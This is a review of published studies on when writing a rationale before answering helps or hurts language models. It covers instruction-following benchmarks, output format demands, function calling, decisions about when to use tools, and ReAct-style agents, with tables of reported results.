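IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with demands that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, whose demands depend on one another. Two were reasoning models, which the paper compared with non-reasoning counterparts. The other 13 gave only the answer in one condition and wrote thoughts about the constraints before answering in the other. When they reasoned, 12 of the 13 met fewer demands on IFEval, and all 13 met fewer on ComplexBench.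 The table shows nine of the 13, ordered by their scores without reasoning.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, gain | ComplexBench, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | −7.4 | −4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | −7.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | −8.3 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | −16.2 | −0.9 |
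| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | +3.4 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | −8.3 | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9% | −4.3 | −5.3 |

A direct IFEval score is a fair measure of instruction-following ability, but it does not predict how many points a model loses. Four models with direct scores between 85% and 87% lost from 0.9 to 8.3 points. The only model that gained was one of the weaker ones.

Li and colleagues read the responses to see what changed. Reasoning helped when an instruction conflicted with how the model usually writes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to end a cover letter with an exact phrase and phone number, it added a full stop when it answered directly, but not when it reasoned about the instruction first. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one. In one case, Claude had to repeat a request and use no commas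 in its response. With reasoning, it repeated one more sentence of the request than it did without reasoning, and that sentence contained a comma.

Some of the losses may come from the scoring. Li and colleagues say they scored only the answer, but one of their examples of harm is a haiku in Italian that meets every requirement, including the ban on commas. It was marked as a failure because the reasoning before it contained commas. They don't report how often this happened.

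*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoids this problem. It tests the same models on IFEval with their reasoning modes on and off, and removes the reasoning before scoring. A response passed only if it met all the prompt's demands. The losses from reasoning were much smaller, at 0.6 to 3.5 points for five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Of four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, three gained 1.5 to 3.3 points and one did not change. With reasoning off, the Hunyuan models had mostly followed instructions less well than the Qwen3 models. We would expect the opposite pattern if reasoning helped only models above some threshold of instruction-following ability.

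These average changes are small, but between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or back. Senthil Kumar grouped the demands by how the Qwen3 models responded. Reasoning helped with one group, which involves counting or coordinating the whole response, and hurt with another, which requires an exact form, such as no commas. This is partly circular for Qwen3, since its results defined the groups. But the Hunyuan models' results were not used to define them, and those models showed the same split more strongly, gaining 11 to 20 points on the first group and losing 5 to 10 on the second.

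Longer answers explain most of the loss on demands for exact form. Final answers were longer on average with reasoning on, which created more chances for errors such as a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the Qwen3 loss on these demands shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

### Attention to the instructions

Li and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Each time a transformer writes a token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to one. The researchers marked the prompt tokens that stated a requirement and averaged the weight on them while the model wrote its answer. In two small models, this attention was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell most in the cases where reasoning led to a failure.

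Some fall in attention to the instructions is almost inevitable, because a rationale adds hundreds of tokens that compete for the same total attention weight. The difference between successes and failures is more informative, but it is only a correlation. If this dilution were the main cause, longer rationales should do more harm, but Li and colleagues found almost no relation between a rationale's length and its effect.

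Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that models attended more to the demands added to a task when they got the task itself wrong. Attention to the demands may compete with attention to the problem, so that too little of either causes a failure.

### Returning a readable choice

Format failures can make a rationale look harmful, as with the small Qwen model that ran out of tokens, but they can also make it look helpful. Ariel and colleagues asked for every final answer inside a box. One large Qwen model left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. If the box were required, all of these would be marked wrong, and the resulting gap would look like a benefit of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues therefore also scored answers by content alone. Human raters agreed with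 this scoring on 98.1% of a sample of the answers it changed from wrong to correct.

Scoring content and format separately shows that requiring a format can also make the reasoning worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to put their reasoning and answer into formats such as JSON, a standard layout for data that programs exchange, and searched for the answer even in responses that broke the format. Six open models averaged 61.5% on science, mathematics and logic questions when they wrote freely and 57.3% when the prompt demanded a format. Software that blocks invalid tokens raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. In the decomposition's terms, demanding a format lowered q, the share of sound rationales, and enforcing it improved only v, the share of usable outputs.

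Three of the newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, performed no worse when the prompt asked for a format. But *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 performed much worse with a format request on the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
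| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose prompt asked for the same content as the JSON prompt, so comparing the last two columns separates the effect of the format from that of a long list of requirements. Fan's layout had separate fields for the known values, the approach and the checked steps, whereas Lee and colleagues' had only two, for reasoning and answer. The longer layout often pushed Haiku past its token limit, which explains much of its loss and probably most of the disagreement. But GPT-4o mini's loss remained when Fan raised the limit enough to prevent any cutoffs.

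Fan attributes the losses to a lack of spare capability, but Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate when they reasoned freely, and only Haiku's accuracy fell sharply. Still, strong models can also lose accuracy on hard enough problems. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, or 7 problems out of 133.

Both papers support letting the model reason freely and formatting the result afterwards. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 82.0% this way, compared with 54.3% when it reasoned and formatted at once. For Lee and colleagues' open models, a separate formatting step significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Someone who wants both a rationale and a structured choice can therefore avoid most of this loss by using a second call to the model for formatting.

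### Deciding when to reason

Li and colleagues tested four remedies for cases where models broke instructions after reasoning. They compared each remedy with always reasoning, but the remedies look weaker against a baseline of never asking the model to reason.

- **Worked examples** of corrected reasoning helped some models and badly hurt others. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
- **Self-reflection** had the model check its answer against each demand and revise it. On IFEval it beat direct answering for seven of 13 models, including Qwen2.5 7B, which reached 74.3% against 63.6% directly. It hurt the smallest Llama, and it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench.
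- **The model's own choice** came from asking it beforehand whether reasoning would help. Models said yes too often. Three Llama models scored exactly as they did when they always reasoned.
- **A trained classifier** predicted for each prompt whether reasoning would help. It needed separate training for each model, on half of the prompts. Li and colleagues recommend it as the most consistent remedy, and it raised Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 69.7% on IFEval. But that model scored 75.2% when it never reasoned, and the classifier fell short of direct answering for ten of 13 models.

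A classifier that always advised against reasoning would match the direct score, so a useful one has to find the few IFEval prompts where reasoning helps. In Senthil Kumar's data, reasoning turned a failure into a pass on 4.8% of prompts for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, so even perfect selection would raise its score only from 76.5% to about 81%. Self-reflection can exceed that kind of limit because it produces a new answer, but Li and colleagues' comparison favours it because they did not test a direct answer followed by the same check.

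Reasoning selectively helps more on tasks where some questions need calculation. The models in *StartLux-Decision* (2026) make a first prediction and reason only when their confidence is low, which happened on about a third of questions or fewer. On decisions that involve a lot of computation, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% this way and 22.3% with reasoning disabled. Selective reasoning made little difference for the 27-billion-parameter model. Low confidence is an imperfect signal of when to reason, because the first prediction was sometimes confident and wrong.

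Small models can learn to choose how much to reason before answering. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by selecting no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. Its accuracy on competition mathematics stayed close to the original level. Its short responses were more accurate than its long ones because it had learned to save long reasoning for hard problems.

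### A threshold for some instructions, a cost for others

The best evidence for a threshold comes from conflicting instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave models several incompatible instructions, each with a priority number, and told them to follow the one with the lowest number. They excluded responses that were cut off or followed none of the instructions, so format failures can't explain the results. The table shows how often the Qwen models obeyed the priority rule with reasoning mode off and on.

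| Model | Off | On | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.3% | 52.9% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 57.1% | 55.9% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.4% | 76.9% | +12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.3% | 74.3% | +11.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.3% | 77.4% | +7.1 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.8% | 53.5% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 53.6% | 69.7% | +16.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 65.8% | 87.5% | +21.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.5% | 91.2% | +18.7 |

Reasoning barely helped the smallest models but helped larger ones a great deal. The gain starts between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 and between 0.8 and 2 billion in Qwen3.5. A model's score without reasoning doesn't reliably predict whether reasoning will help, since Qwen3.5 2B started lower than Qwen3 1.7B but gained 16 points, while Qwen3 1.7B gained nothing. To follow the rule, the model also has to find the numbers and compare them, a step worth writing down. This resembles the counting and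 coordination that reasoning helped with on IFEval.

Reasoning can also make a model follow the wrong instruction more often. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), prompts for a translation task supplied a special meaning for a word, and a fifth of them included an instruction to ignore it. Qwen3-8B used the supplied meaning in 56.7% of all its responses without reasoning and 98.6% with it. Because only four-fifths of the prompts called for that meaning, Qwen3-8B with reasoning must have used it in at least 93% of the cases where it should have ignored it. GPT-5.5, by contrast, made this mistake in 29% of such cases without reasoning and in none with reasoning.

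The evidence suggests that demands about exact form reduce performance in both weak and strong models, not only in those below some threshold of ability. The loss varies between models of similar ability, and it shrinks when the demands don't lengthen the answers and the scorer ignores the reasoning. Following instructions well doesn't remove the conflict between rules and task. Qi, Peng and colleagues took problems that a model had already solved and added five demands that its own solution had met. GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 90.9% on the instruction-following test IFEval, solved only 50.8% of the programming problems it had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust of the 21 models, still solved 91.4% of its problems across mathematics, programming and questions that combine several facts. Part of the loss is ordinary variation, since models retested on longer paraphrases of mathematics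 problems, with no added demands, also failed 2% to 7% of those they had solved.

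## Tool use: whether to act, and which function to call

Developers connect language models to outside programs such as calculators, search engines and booking systems. They describe each program to the model as a function with a name and arguments, and the model uses it by writing a call in a fixed format. The model has to decide whether a request needs a call, which function to call, and what arguments to give it. Reasoning first can affect any of these decisions, improving some and making others worse.

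### From no reasoning to 512 tokens

Qi's experiment varied how much a model could write before calling a function. The 200 tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, and each gave the model a request and two to four functions. When the model reached its token limit, the test program cut off the reasoning and prompted the model for the call. A call counted as correct only if the function and all its arguments were right.

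| Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

All three models did best with 32 tokens of reasoning. The larger Qwen model gained 42 points at that length and lost 22.5 at 256 tokens, while the smaller one gained 20 and lost 19. Reasoning also began to hurt the larger model sooner, by 128 tokens. A capability threshold can't describe this pattern, because reasoning helped both models at one length and hurt both at another. The two models peaked at the same tested length, although an earlier peak for the stronger one would have fit the theory of optimal length.

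Even at 32 tokens, reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. With it, the smaller Qwen model corrected 60 tasks it had got wrong when answering directly, but failed 20 it had got right. Choosing the better of the two conditions for each task would have raised its score from 64% to 74%. Qi tried to make that choice based on how uncertain the model was about which function to call before it reasoned, but no cut-off beat always allowing 32 tokens.

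In a finer-grained test on 100 of the tasks, the smaller model scored 68% with 8 tokens, 69% with 16 and 63% with 32. Qi concludes that the best length is 8 to 16 tokens. A gap of six tasks is weak evidence for that, though 16 tokens also scored highest on the full set of 200, with 71.5% for the smaller model and 84.5% for the larger. Sixteen tokens is about a dozen words, enough to identify the job but not to work through it.

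### Which errors reasoning removed and added

Qi sorted the smaller Qwen model's failures by type. The figures are shares of all 200 tasks.

| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Right function, wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 30.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
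| 128 | 51.5% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 32.5% | 20.0% | 23.5% | 1.5% |

With 32 tokens of reasoning, the model almost stopped choosing the wrong function from the list. In one task, it had to find the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. It wrote that it could use Heron's formula, then called the function named after that formula.

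Wrong arguments became more common with 32 tokens of reasoning, mainly because the model chose the right function more often. Among calls to the right function, 31% had wrong arguments with no reasoning, 33% with 32 tokens and 52% with 256. Brief reasoning therefore improved the choice of function but not the arguments, and long reasoning made both worse.

The larger model's gain has a different source. When it answered directly, it picked a wrong function from the list in 16% of tasks and invented one in fewer than 1%. Better function choice can therefore explain at most 17 of the 42 points it gained. The rest must come from better arguments or more readable calls. Qi can't break down the model's failures at 128 tokens and above because the experiment saved only the first 300 characters of each output.

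Format problems explain part of the pattern at short lengths. On 100 tasks, Qi repeated the format instruction just before the smaller model wrote its call. This raised the model's direct score from 41% to 48% and its score with 32 tokens from 63% to 75%. But it lowered the score with 256 tokens from 22% to 15%, so forgetting the format does not explain the collapse at that length.

### Naming the function first

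Qi also tried a template that ends with the word "Function:", so the model has to name a function before it writes anything else. The model then lists the main arguments, all within about 30 tokens, and writes the call. With this template the smaller Qwen model scored 64% and the larger one 83%, almost the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. Neither model called an invented function in any of the 200 tasks.

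The template asks for reasons before the arguments but not before the function name, so it is rationale-first for the arguments and closer to answer-first for the function. With this template, neither model chose a wrong function from the list. The smaller model chose a wrong one in 30.5% of tasks when it had to write the whole call immediately. This suggests that it could identify the right function without any reasoning, but that the direct-answer prompt failed to elicit this ability. If so, some of the apparent gain from reasoning comes from a better prompt.

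Even at 256 tokens, where accuracy collapsed, the models may still have been able to choose the right function. In another test, Qi let them reason freely, then had software compare the probabilities of the listed function names and insert the most likely one into the call. With 256 tokens of reasoning, neither model called a wrong function in any task. Accuracy rose from 25% to 58% for the smaller model and from 18% to 33.5% for the larger one, and the remaining failures were in the arguments.

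Qi describes long reasoning as actively misdirecting the models, but they may instead have finished the task and kept writing. If a rationale had led a model to the wrong function, the most likely name on the list should often have been wrong too. Neither Qwen model ever stopped before its limit, even with 512 tokens. Phi-3-mini stopped early in 68% of tasks when it had 256 tokens, and it never fell below its score for answering directly. A model that keeps writing after it has finished may start on a new, made-up task, which would explain a call to a photosynthesis function in reply to a question about the weather. In some of the software-assisted runs, the larger Qwen model wrote a new request where the arguments should have been.

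Qi draws the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. Qi argues that since the Qwen models had no natural stopping point, the limit can't have pushed them past one, so the quality of the reasoning itself must have declined. Reading the full rationales would help to settle this.

### The same benchmark with a reasoning mode

The experiment tested only single calls in one category of one benchmark, using models of at most 7 billion parameters with no reasoning mode. Its direct scores also look low. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.5% in the same category for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which also has no reasoning mode, using a prompt that simply described the functions. That is about 50 points higher than the experiment's direct score for a larger Qwen model. The prompts and scoring may differ, but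 the models' abilities are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

Taheri and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on. The benchmark's "live" tasks are requests that users contributed, and its makers wrote the others.

| Parameters | Live, off | Live, on | Gain | Other, off | Other, on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.9% | 57.7% | +34.8 | 62.3% | 76.5% | +14.2 |
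| 1.7 billion | 65.0% | 72.8% | +7.8 | 81.1% | 84.0% | +2.9 |
| 4 billion | 74.6% | 86.7% | +12.1 | 91.9% | 94.1% | +2.2 |
| 8 billion | 74.5% | 83.3% | +8.8 | 93.8% | 94.9% | +1.1 |

Reasoning helped models of every size, and the smallest most. The gains on the live tasks are rough estimates, because the average weights four categories equally and two of them have only 40 tasks combined. The gains on the other tasks are steadier, though the larger models had little room to improve.

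The smallest model depended on reasoning even more after Taheri and colleagues compressed its weights. On the tasks that users did not contribute, its score without reasoning fell from 62.3% to 16.8%, while its score with reasoning fell only from 76.4% to 69.2%. Compression barely affected the models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, with or without reasoning.

Long reasoning therefore does not always harm function calling, even in models smaller than those whose performance collapsed. The Qwen3 models had learned in training how to reason at length and when to stop, whereas Qi's older Qwen models kept writing until the program stopped them.

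### Telling when to act, and being ready to act

All of the Berkeley tasks described above require a function call. In practice, a model also gets requests that it can answer without a tool, that leave out necessary information, or that none of its tools can handle. Some models fail to make calls they should, while others make calls they shouldn't, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a model makes.

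*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to call a tool. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should call the tool and its accuracy on cases where it shouldn't. Google's gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 64%, but gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

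Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates two properties behind such a score. **Sensitivity** is how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The **criterion** is how much evidence it needs before it acts. Both come from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of cases calling for action in which the model acts, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of the other cases in which it acts:

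- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value of c is positive when the model is biased against acting and negative when it is biased toward it.

Suppose reasoning makes two models readier to act by the same amount, without making either better at judging when it should act. The rates below are invented.

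| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager, direct answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.29 | 70% |
| Eager, with reasoning | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.1 | −0.73 | 66.5% |
| Reluctant, direct answer | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.1 | +0.73 | 66.5% |
| Reluctant, with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 | +0.29 | 70% |

For the eager model, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. With reasoning, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.57) is 0.18, so d′ is 1.10 and c is −0.73. The model acts in more of the cases that call for action, but its false alarm rate rises by 17 points while its hit rate rises by 10, so accuracy falls by 3.5 points. The reluctant model gains 3.5 points from the same shift. With a d′ of 1.1, no criterion can raise balanced accuracy above 71%, so a larger improvement requires a higher d′.

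### What a reasoning mode changes

Dong and colleagues built a test that measures both properties on one scale for every model. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A humidifier, for example, suits a very dry room but not a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, and the right answer is "Yes" if the score is above zero.

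The researchers then fitted a curve to how often each model answers "Yes" at each score. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is the criterion. These measure the same things as d′ and c, but on different scales. Across 18 models, sensitivity on this test correlated at about 0.7 with sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act.

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues compare models with reasoning modes off and on. A dash means the fitted criterion fell outside the range of scores.

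| Model | Sensitivity, off | Sensitivity, on | Criterion, off | Criterion, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.04 | 0.42 | – | +1.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 0.28 | 0.49 | – | +2.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.56 | 0.66 | +2.87 | +1.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.53 | +2.78 | +1.69 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | +2.59 | +2.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 | 0.61 | +2.86 | +1.99 |
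| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.51 | +2.36 | +2.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.57 | 0.53 | +2.67 | +1.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | +0.14 | +0.40 |

Reasoning significantly raised sensitivity only in the four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B's answers favored using a hotplate on both very cold and very hot food. With reasoning, its output included the explanation that a hotplate would make hot food hotter, and its answer for the very hot food was "No".

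The line at 4 billion parameters is less sharp than the significance tests suggest, since Qwen3-8B gained almost as much as Qwen3.5-4B (0.09 against 0.10). The gain seems to depend more on how well a model could already tell the cases apart. Models that did this fairly well gained little, and the four largest all lost slightly, though not significantly. This is the reverse of the usual capability threshold, where only models above a certain level benefit. There could still be a minimum ability needed to benefit, because three of the smallest Qwen models gave no usable curve in at least one mode and were left out of the comparison.

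In several larger models, reasoning mostly changed the criterion. The criterion moved significantly towards acting in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and in the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B rejected a rivet gun for both a joint that was coming apart and one that was jammed and over-tightened. With reasoning, it accepted the rivet gun for the loose joint but still rejected it for the jammed one. Qwen3-32B's criterion was already close to zero and did not move towards acting.

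Shifting a model's criterion toward acting usually helps on this test, because most of the models start out reluctant, but it could hurt on others. Qwen3.5-9B had a criterion of +2.88 (reluctant) on the physical questions in the main run but −0.52 (too eager) on When2Call. Dong and colleagues did not run the other tests with reasoning on, but they trained four models to be readier to act, and the shift carried over to six other tests. Balanced accuracy rose wherever a model had started out reluctant, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had started out eager.

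Part of the apparent reluctance to act may also be a preference for the word "No". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, the three Qwen3.5 models they tested still mostly answered "No", which now meant approving the action. Reasoning may have weakened this preference rather than made the models more willing to act.

The prompt asked for a single word, so any reasoning came from the model's reasoning mode. These results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer asked a model to justify its decision to act. In Wu and colleagues' clinical tests, using a reasoning mode and requesting a rationale had opposite effects on most of the Qwen3 models.

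### When reasoning takes the place of a call

In Dong and colleagues' test, the model judges whether a tool would help someone with a task such as drying out a room, which the model can't do by reasoning. A model asked to count the atoms in a molecule, however, can try to work out the answer without a tool.

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, a question about a molecule and a tool that could count the atoms. When a prompt showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose, ran out of tokens without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. With four other wordings, it called the tool and was right each time.

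On molecule questions, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off averaged 92% when it had tools, but only 52% when it wrote out its reasoning without them. With tools, it was limited to 256 tokens per question, so if it began by counting in prose, it could easily run out before it called a tool.

A model can make fewer tool calls and still answer more accurately. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B coordinated helpers that could search the web, run code and read files. Turning on the coordinator's reasoning cut its average from 2.7 tool calls per question to 1.1. On competition mathematics, it stopped calling tools altogether, and its accuracy rose from 20% to 55%. Accuracy also rose on three of the other four tests and fell slightly on the fourth.

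In the case studies by Żywot and colleagues, reasoning sometimes improved the choice of tool and sometimes made it worse. Without reasoning, the coordinator tried to open a video with a tool that did not exist, and repeated the call 15 times. With reasoning, it identified the problem and found the line of dialogue with one web search. In other cases, reasoning led it to do a calculation itself and get it wrong, when without reasoning it had correctly run code, or to conclude that an online document was inaccessible without searching for it. Żywot and colleagues attribute these failures to the model relying on its own reasoning instead of checking, but they selected the cases to illustrate the problem and don't report how common it is.

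Reasoning also did not improve overall tool selection when models had to search more than 16,000 functions and list the ones a request needed. Dai, Song and colleagues tested this in *ToolSearcher* (2026), scoring the lists by F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary functions.

| Model | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 44.3 | 39.2 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.3 | 38.8 | −3.5 |
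| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.1 | 26.8 | −19.3 |

Qwen3.6-27B, the newest of the three models, had the highest score without reasoning and lost by far the most with it. Dai and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can broaden a search beyond what the request needs. That would explain a longer list with more unnecessary functions, but the model also found fewer of the necessary ones, 27.5% with reasoning compared with 49% without it. Dai and colleagues give no error bars and don't report how many runs ended before the model gave its list.

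Dai and colleagues also trained two smaller models for the task, with and without a written reasoning step before each search. The step lowered F1 from 51.3 to 46.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 53.1 to 49.6 for a 4-billion-parameter one. With the step, the smaller model got the complete list exactly right slightly more often, in 33.1% of tasks instead of 31.6%. They noticed that the written steps often just paraphrased the request. The training rewarded finding and selecting the right functions but did not score the reasoning, so it did little to directly encourage more useful plans.

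## Reasoning before each step of a longer task

Unlike a single function call, a longer task requires a series of choices, and the agent sees the result of each before making the next. Small differences in accuracy therefore add up. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 98% of steps right finishes 55% of such tasks, and one that gets 99% right finishes 74%. If writing a rationale before each step added that one point of accuracy, the completion rate would rise by 19 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and real agents can often recover from a mistake. Each rationale also stays in the text the agent reads at later steps, so it can help or mislead the agent there too.

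### Thought, action and observation

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out a format that many later agents use. The model writes a thought, then an action such as a search. A program carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text, and the model writes its next thought. A thought doesn't affect the outside world and only adds to what the model reads before it acts. For comparison, they made an actions-only prompt by deleting the thoughts from the worked examples in the ReAct prompt.

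They tested both prompts on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. In HotpotQA, the model had to search Wikipedia for facts and link them, and in Fever it had to search Wikipedia to check claims. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, and WebShop is a simulated shop with more than a million products.

| Task | Actions only | With thoughts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.7% | 27.4% | +1.7 |
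| Fever | 58.9% | 60.9% | +2.0 |
| WebShop | 30.1% | 40.0% | +9.9 |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | 45% | 71% | +26 |

The worst of the six ALFWorld prompts with thoughts scored 48%, higher than the best prompt without them. In one game, the actions-only agent failed to recognize that the pepper shaker it needed was not in the sink, and kept trying impossible actions. The ALFWorld chores can take more than 50 steps, while the question-answering runs rarely needed more than seven, which may partly explain why the gains differ so much.

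The two largest gains were on ALFWorld and WebShop, where the worked examples had thoughts only at important points and the model decided when to write its own. The examples for question answering had a thought before each action. Yao and colleagues also tested frequent thoughts on ALFWorld, limited to the current situation and what remained to be done. The best prompt of that kind scored 53%, compared with 71% for occasional thoughts that could also break the goal into parts or suggest where to look for an object.

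On HotpotQA, the full loop scored slightly lower than chain-of-thought prompting without searching, which scored 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failures from both methods. They attributed 47% of the full loop's failures to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. For chain-of-thought prompting, they attributed 16% of failures to faulty reasoning and 56% to made-up facts or reasoning, which they did not find in the full loop's failures.

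### A size threshold that training removed

Yao and colleagues also tested smaller versions of PaLM on HotpotQA, comparing direct answers, chain-of-thought prompting, actions only and ReAct. They then fine-tuned the two smaller models (trained them further) on 3,000 successful runs of each method. This is how ReAct ranked among the four methods.

| PaLM parameters | Prompted with examples | Fine-tuned |
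|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | fourth | first |
| 62 billion | fourth | first |
| 540 billion | third | not tested |

With prompting alone, adding thoughts to actions lowered the score at 8 and 62 billion parameters and raised it at 540 billion. After fine-tuning, thoughts helped at both of the smaller sizes, so the apparent size threshold somewhere above 62 billion seems specific to prompting. When fine-tuned with ReAct, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every method prompted on the 62-billion model, and the 62-billion model beat every method prompted on the 540-billion model.

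The method therefore required a large model only when the model had to learn the format from a handful of examples. Yao and colleagues attribute the small models' poor results to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting that way. However, the thoughts do not account for all of the improvement over chain-of-thought prompting. Fine-tuning on actions alone also did much better than fine-tuning on either method without searching, presumably because looking up facts is a more general skill than memorising them. Only ReAct's lead over the actions-only method measures what the thoughts added.

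### Changing the thoughts in the examples

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that the thoughts explained ReAct's success. They rewrote the thoughts in the worked examples for ALFWorld and measured how often four newer models completed the chores. In one version, they gathered all the thoughts into a plan at the start. In others, they reversed the order of the subtasks within each thought, replaced the guidance with explanations of why some earlier actions had failed, or replaced it with a stock prompting phrase unrelated to the chore.

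| Thoughts in the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Subtasks reversed | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Explanations of failures | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |

The three GPT models lost little or nothing from any of these changes, and they gained 17 to 20 points when the thoughts came as one plan at the start. Using worked examples of a different kind of chore hurt performance. When both examples were of a different kind, no model completed more than 6.6% of its games. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate similar examples, and that neither the content of the thoughts nor their place between actions matters much.

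That conclusion does not fit Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score with the original thoughts. Its success rate fell by almost half with the stock phrase and with the explanations of failures. Opus and GPT-4 played only 60 games in each condition, so the drop from 56.6% to 50% is a difference of four games, while the drop to 30% is a difference of 16.

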